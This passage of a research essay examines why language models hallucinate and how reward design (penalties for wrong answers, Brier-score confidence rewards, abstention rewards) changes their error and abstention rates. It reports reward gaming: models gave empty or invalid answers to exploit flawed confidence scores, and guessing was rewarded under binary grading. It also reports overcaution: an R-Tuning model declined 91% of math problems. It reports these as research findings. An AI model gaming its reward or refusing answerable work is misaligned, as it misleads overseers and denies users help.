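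In 2025, Anthropic found a similar mechanism in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

In chats, features associated with being unable to answer were active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated features for known answers, which suppressed the default features and allowed the model to answer "basketball". Batkin's unfamiliar name did not, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question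 about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known answers, although the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

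These experiments cover only part of the mechanism. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The Karpathy explanation also rests on a close study of one question, which can't show how many hallucinations have the same cause.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

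A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact that someone asks about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) measured this difference in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It tested them with questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group.

A simple measure of how concentrated a model's internal activity was before it began to answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 for every model and type of name. It separated famous names from obscure but real ones equally well, so the measure wasn't merely picking up names that looked odd. Yet this signal had almost no effect on what the models said. In 2,520 answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once.

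The signal was much less useful for famous athletes. All four models recognised their names, but the larger models had far more of the facts. On a strict standard, the smallest model described none of the 42 athletes fully correctly, and the other three got 2, 10 and 19 right. On a more lenient standard that required only the key facts, the scores were 6, 16, 24 and 33. No internal measure reliably separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Semantic entropy did this better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but was worse than the internal measure at picking out invented names.

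The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* gives a more extreme example from a small Google model. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the features for familiar names still affected its behaviour in the usual way, even though the fact it had stored was wrong. A model that uses familiarity to decide when to answer would not decline this question.

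The evidence on new subjects is also mixed. Signals of familiarity carry over well. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, classifiers trained on one type of name usually worked on the others, and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in two families of models, classifiers kept 96–101% of their performance when moved to another language. Predictions of whether an answer will be right have carried over less well, as Kadavath and colleagues found for story completion and Farquhar and colleagues for classifiers of internal activity.

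This is a reason to doubt that abstention becomes easier with scale. A larger model recognises more names, so more of the questions it can't answer will be about familiar people and places. It would then need a signal of whether it knows the particular fact, like the model that knows some Māori and has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

### How many errors can current models catch?

A model's stated confidence is still a poor guide to its accuracy on difficult questions. In an informal test of GPT-4's predictions, events it rated 80% likely happened only 60–75% of the time, and events it rated 20% likely happened 35–40% of the time. Newer models are also overconfident. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested in a consistency-check experiment on SimpleQA were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty for errors.

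We can use the same experiment to estimate how many errors a better signal could catch. Its consistency check, a simple version of semantic entropy, compared two answers to the same question and withheld the first if they disagreed. The shares below are approximate because they come from rounded published scores, for prompts that contained only the question.

| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Remaining answers that were wrong |
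|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 37% |

For three of the four models, the check caught about two-thirds of the errors, but it also withheld between a seventh and a quarter of the correct answers. Those models had a usable sign that an answer was wrong and gave it anyway, as the incentive view predicts.

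Claude Opus 4.5's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean it has less self-knowledge. It had already declined about a third of the questions without the check, while the other three models had declined at most 7%. The errors easiest to detect were probably among the questions it declined, so those that remained were harder to catch. GPT-5-mini's well-placed abstentions also suggest it had a real signal of when it did not know.

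These figures can be converted to AUROC, the measure Farquhar and colleagues used. For a check that either passes or withholds each answer, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers kept. It is about 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, 0.71 for Grok 4 and 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy on much weaker models. The earlier test used different questions and ten answers instead of two. Even so, there is little sign that errors have become easier to detect as models have improved.

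The last column of the table shows how often a model was wrong when its two answers agreed. When GPT-5 gave the same answer twice, it was wrong a quarter of the time. More samples would expose some of these errors. A model that gives a particular wrong date 60% of the time has a 36% chance of giving it in both of two attempts, but is very unlikely to give it in all of ten. Other errors would recur in every sample because the model has learned something false. The two answers agreed in about a third of the SimpleQA errors by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so at most roughly a third of these models' errors are ones they would make every time.

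The capability view better explains fully consistent errors. If nothing in a model's answers distinguishes a learned falsehood from a fact, a penalty for errors can't train the model to withhold the falsehood without also withholding the fact. The model would need better information, from training or from a search.

Some errors occur even though the model has the information. Hu and colleagues found that models confused similar scientists despite knowing the relevant facts. They also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, each with a tempting option that a practical constraint in the question ruled out. DeepSeek's model chose wrongly 36.4% of the time, Anthropic's 16.2%, OpenAI's 8.8% and Google's 3.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to strong associations from pretraining that override the details of the question. A signal that detects unfamiliar names would not catch these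 errors, because the questions contain nothing unfamiliar. Repeated sampling might catch some, but if the association is strong enough, the model will make the same choice each time.

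## Whether rewarding honest uncertainty reduces hallucination, and what it costs

If models guess because their training rewards guessing, a reward that penalizes wrong answers should make them guess less. The direct test is to train two copies of a model identically except for the reward for abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* came close to this with unanswerable mathematics problems. Answerable questions are a harder test, because a more cautious model may also withhold correct answers.

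### A penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on factual questions in *TruthRL*. (This is a different Wei from the one who built SimpleQA.) Their reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and a second language model marks the answers. For comparison, they trained other copies with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

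The training algorithm, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the responses with one another. Each response gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question about a stranger's birthday twice, once with "I don't know" and once with a wrong date. Under binary grading both responses earn −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward they earn 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong date has an advantage of −1.

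The calculation becomes more interesting when the model sometimes gets the question right. The following table works it out for groups of four responses.

| Group of four responses | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | n/a | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
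| 3 right, 1 abstention | +0.58 | −1.73 | n/a |

Training encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and discourages it when there are more right answers than wrong. This matches the 50% threshold for an error penalty of 1. The model learns this threshold from its own record on each question, so nobody has to label in advance which questions it can answer. Wei and colleagues say that training discourages abstention in any group with at least one right answer, but the second row shows that, by their own formula, training can still encourage it.

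They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered with retrieved documents in one condition and from memory in the other. These are the averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | From memory: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
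| None beyond the released model | 38% | 54% | 8% | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Binary reward | 52% | 48% | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 44% | 19% | 37% | 31% | 21% | 49% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward led to less than half as many errors as the binary one, but also to 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions with documents and 6 fewer without. The two copies differed only in their reward, so this is much cleaner evidence for the incentive view than any comparison of commercial models.

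When given documents, the cautious copy gave about 3.7 fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost. It is therefore the better model for that task if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 27% of the benefit of a right one. When answering from memory, it gave 7.5 fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost.

The cautious copy was also fairly good at choosing what to withhold. If we treat the two copies as one model with and without caution, the three-way reward led it to withhold 61% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones when documents were available. A trained model can thus do nearly as well with one answer as the consistency check does by comparing two. That check withheld 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, on different questions.

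On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no version of the model got right, the cautious copy abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary copy hallucinated on nearly all of them. Wei and colleagues also had three models mark the CRAG answers. The cautious copy's error rate stayed between 18% and 20%, so it probably hadn't just learned to exploit one marker's quirks.

### Small models after training, large models before

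The researchers repeated the experiment on models of several sizes. This table gives results on CRAG with documents, before and after training with the three-way reward.

| Model | Parameters | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 45% → 16% | 45% → 38% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 45% → 22% | 47% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 38% → 17% | 49% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 44% → 19% | 49% → 57% |
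| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 27% → 18% | 56% → 58% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 26% → 17% | 59% → 58% |

Before this training, the two largest models made far fewer errors than the smaller ones, as the capability view predicts. Afterwards, all six had error rates between 16% and 22%, and both 3-billion-parameter models made fewer errors than the 70-billion-parameter model had before. The larger models still gave more right answers. On these questions, size mostly affected how many a model could answer, and the reward had a larger effect than size on how often it was wrong.

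On the same questions, GPT-5 got 67% right and 25% wrong, more of each than the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison favours Llama, which had been trained on questions of this kind.

### Caution on unfamiliar questions

None of the other three question sets appeared in the training, so they help to rule out the possibility that a model learned only to be cautious about CRAG's questions and nothing about its own limits. When given documents, Llama 3.1 8B made errors on 25% of NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, after training with the three-way reward, and on 41% after training with the binary reward. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from more than one document, the error rates were 15% and 37%.

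MuSiQue has the hardest questions, which take several steps to answer. Errors there fell from 74% to 16%, but right answers also fell by more than two-fifths, from 26% to 15%. The cautious copy's net score was still slightly below zero.

The model's caution also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its error rate was 13%, compared with 16% for the untrained model, and accuracy rose from 83% to 85%. It declined only 3% of the problems, so it had not become reluctant to answer in general.

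R-Tuning, an older method, failed this test badly when Wei and colleagues implemented it. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it never got a question right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know", then trained the model to imitate the revised answers. On GSM8K, this model declined 91% of the problems and solved 2%. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it. Teaching a model to abstain by example can therefore do more harm than the guessing it is meant to prevent.

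All of these tests use short questions with answers that a grader can check, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would also avoid inventing details in a long essay or a conversation.

### A reward for accurate confidence

An abstention gives the user no answer at all, even when the model has a reasonable guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had models answer every question and state how confident they were. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is:

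reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness. The second is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the stated confidence was 90%, but only 0.01 if it was 10%.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is:

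p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model controls *q*, and the last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Any other stated confidence, higher or lower, reduces the expected reward. For an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, the results are:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 90% | −0.27 |
| 100% | −0.40 |

When the model is honest about its confidence, its expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The reward needs this second property because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

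Some other ways of scoring confidence have the same flaw even when the reward also includes correctness. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, penalises confident errors without limit. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model honestly reports 30% confidence, its expected score is −0.31 points, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberate error scores higher on average whenever the honest answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. In an artificial game in which models had to predict the next of a series of random draws, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34% right. The problem did not appear when the researchers used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, so models do not always exploit a flawed reward.

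### Confidence on and off the training task

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared their method with training that rewarded only correctness, and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

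| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration gap | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63% | 7 points | 54% | 24 points |
| Correctness and confidence | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

The confidence term lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other sets. The model trained only for correctness almost always stated 90–100% confidence, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. On the other six sets, it was also worse calibrated than the model it started from. The incentive view would predict this from a reward that never penalises overconfidence.

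The pattern was similar when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, another open model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems reduced the calibration gap on mathematics from 26 points to 10, with almost no change in accuracy.

Some of the results behind the averages for new subjects were poor. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model trained for confidence got only 12% of questions right. Its confidence was off by 34 points on average, nearly all of it overconfidence, though this was much better than the 88 points for the model trained only for correctness. A model that attached 12% confidence to every answer would have had a better Brier score, 0.11 instead of 0.24. On CommonsenseQA, an easier test where the model trained for confidence got 91% right, its confidence was off by 30 points, and most of that gap must have been underconfidence.

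This method also doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since *p*² is never negative, even a guess at a stranger's birthday earns very slightly more than declining to answer. A guess given with a stated confidence of 0.3% isn't a hallucination in the strict sense, because it isn't a falsehood stated as fact. But the user has to see the number and pay attention to it. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and that it may be better to withhold such answers. A developer could hide every answer below a chosen confidence level, but this would work only as well as the model's calibration on that subject.

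Damani and colleagues compared their method with an abstention reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these values and subtracting 1 gives the three-way reward used in the CRAG experiments. The model trained this way had a calibration gap of 31 points on HotpotQA, compared with 3 for their method. However, during the test the researchers told it never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. The result shows that learning when to abstain does not teach a model to state its confidence accurately, but it provides little evidence about whether the model learned to abstain on the right questions.

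### Withheld right answers

A cautious model declines some questions it would have answered correctly. Comparing the binary and three-way copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B suggests that, with and without documents, roughly 12% to 22% of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. Qwen lost more accuracy than Llama, about 10 percentage points in each condition. With documents, its right answers fell from 48% to 38% and its errors from 50% to 15%. Without documents, its right answers fell from 29% to 19% and its errors from 71% to 13%.

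Damani and colleagues suggest another possible drawback. A model that learns early in training to decline hard problems may stop attempting them, and so never find the solutions it could have reached. This could explain part of the lost accuracy on MuSiQue, but neither group tested it.

The developer can adjust the balance by changing the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for an abstention, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG. The last two columns show the resulting models' scores with error penalties of 1 and 3.

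| Reward for abstaining | Answer if more than this sure | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best and that a positive reward leads to excessive abstention. That is true on their own measure, which sets the penalty for an error at 1, but whether abstention is excessive depends on how bad an error is. If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the most cautious of the three models is the best.

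A faulty grader can also make a model far too cautious. When the researchers replaced the marking model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of questions, and the published scores imply that it got none right. Such a checker may reject correct answers because of their wording. If it wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of right answers, answering pays only when:

p > 1 / (2 × (1 − r))

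With an accurate grader, the model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 67% if the grader rejects a quarter of right answers, and if it rejects half, the model can never gain by answering. Such mistakes matter less under binary grading, because a wrongly rejected answer scores no worse than an abstention. Developers who want to penalise errors therefore need more accurate graders than those who only reward correct answers.

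### Would users put up with it?

The strongest objection to these rewards is commercial. *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, a *Science* news story that a reader copied to Slashdot, suggests that people might go elsewhere if ChatGPT admitted ignorance too often. It quotes Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, as saying that "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product".

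Xing's objection is compatible with the claim that a different reward would change the model. It implies that companies have a reason not to use one, so incentives would still explain hallucination. If he is right, changing the leaderboards would not be enough, because users would still reward the model that always has an answer, especially when they couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

How many users would leave depends on how often a cautious model declines their questions. The abstention rates in these experiments would greatly overstate refusals in everyday use, because they come from question sets on which the models did badly. Training for caution also need not make a model less informative. On CRAG, training raised the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B declined from 8% to 24%, but it also raised the share it answered correctly from 49% to 57%.

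Since Xing made his prediction, Google and OpenAI have also released models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, that abstain more than their predecessors on AA-Omniscience. This shows that both companies were willing to take the risk, but not how their users reacted. OpenAI has said that it changed the grading in Astra's reinforcement learning, but not what the new grading rewards, so Astra can't be used to test the three-way reward.

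One reply to Xing is that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which usually does little harm, with an overstated capacity limit for a lift. A chatbot for casual questions could answer freely, while a medical or engineering product could use a much higher confidence threshold. A single model might serve both. When the researchers told four leading models the score for abstaining, the models abstained more as that score rose, but they remained overconfident at the higher thresholds.

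Training with one fixed penalty for wrong answers gives a model a single confidence threshold for answering. If a model instead states its confidence accurately, developers can set a different threshold for each product. The model can then offer a doubtful answer as a guess instead of refusing, which many users would probably prefer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplified by sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

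Methods that compare repeated answers add computation to every question, and generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. Training does most of the extra computation once, before release, and a model trained with the three-way reward needs only one answer per question. The version that states its confidence wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness, because it also wrote an analysis of its doubts. Without the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens, about a quarter more than the model trained only for correctness, and kept most of the benefit, with a calibration gap of 9 points compared with that model's 37.

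The same experiment helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra reasoning. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to write a similar analysis, its calibration gap fell from 37 to 34 points. Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty did much less than rewarding it for stating that uncertainty accurately.

### One penalty among ten tests

The incentives on public leaderboards have begun to change, most visibly at Artificial Analysis. Version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index combined ten tests, and according to the descriptions on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, only AA-Omniscience explicitly penalizes wrong guesses. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, uses binary grading. GDPval-AA ranks models by blind comparisons of their work, so a confident error lowers a model's ranking only if the judge notices it.

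AA-Omniscience also comes close to an open rubric, because its instructions favour admitting ignorance over giving a wrong answer. But they don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't work out how confident it should be before answering.

Avoiding hallucination counts for only 5% of the overall index, compared with 10% for accuracy on the same test. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is worth about 2 points on the index. That could change the order of two closely matched models, but a developer could easily gain more by improving its model's coding or office work.

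The choice of measure can also penalise a model for learning, because the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. The hypothetical model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and 27 wrong, and abstains on 3, has a rate of 27/30, or 90%. It gets 7.0 index points for accuracy and 0.5 for avoiding hallucination. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it had declined, it would get 7.1 points for accuracy, but its rate would rise to 27/29, or 93%, which gives only 0.34 points. Its total would fall from 7.50 to 7.44 despite one more right answer and no more wrong ones. Its net score would rise from 43 to 44, so a leaderboard that used net score would penalise errors without penalising learning.
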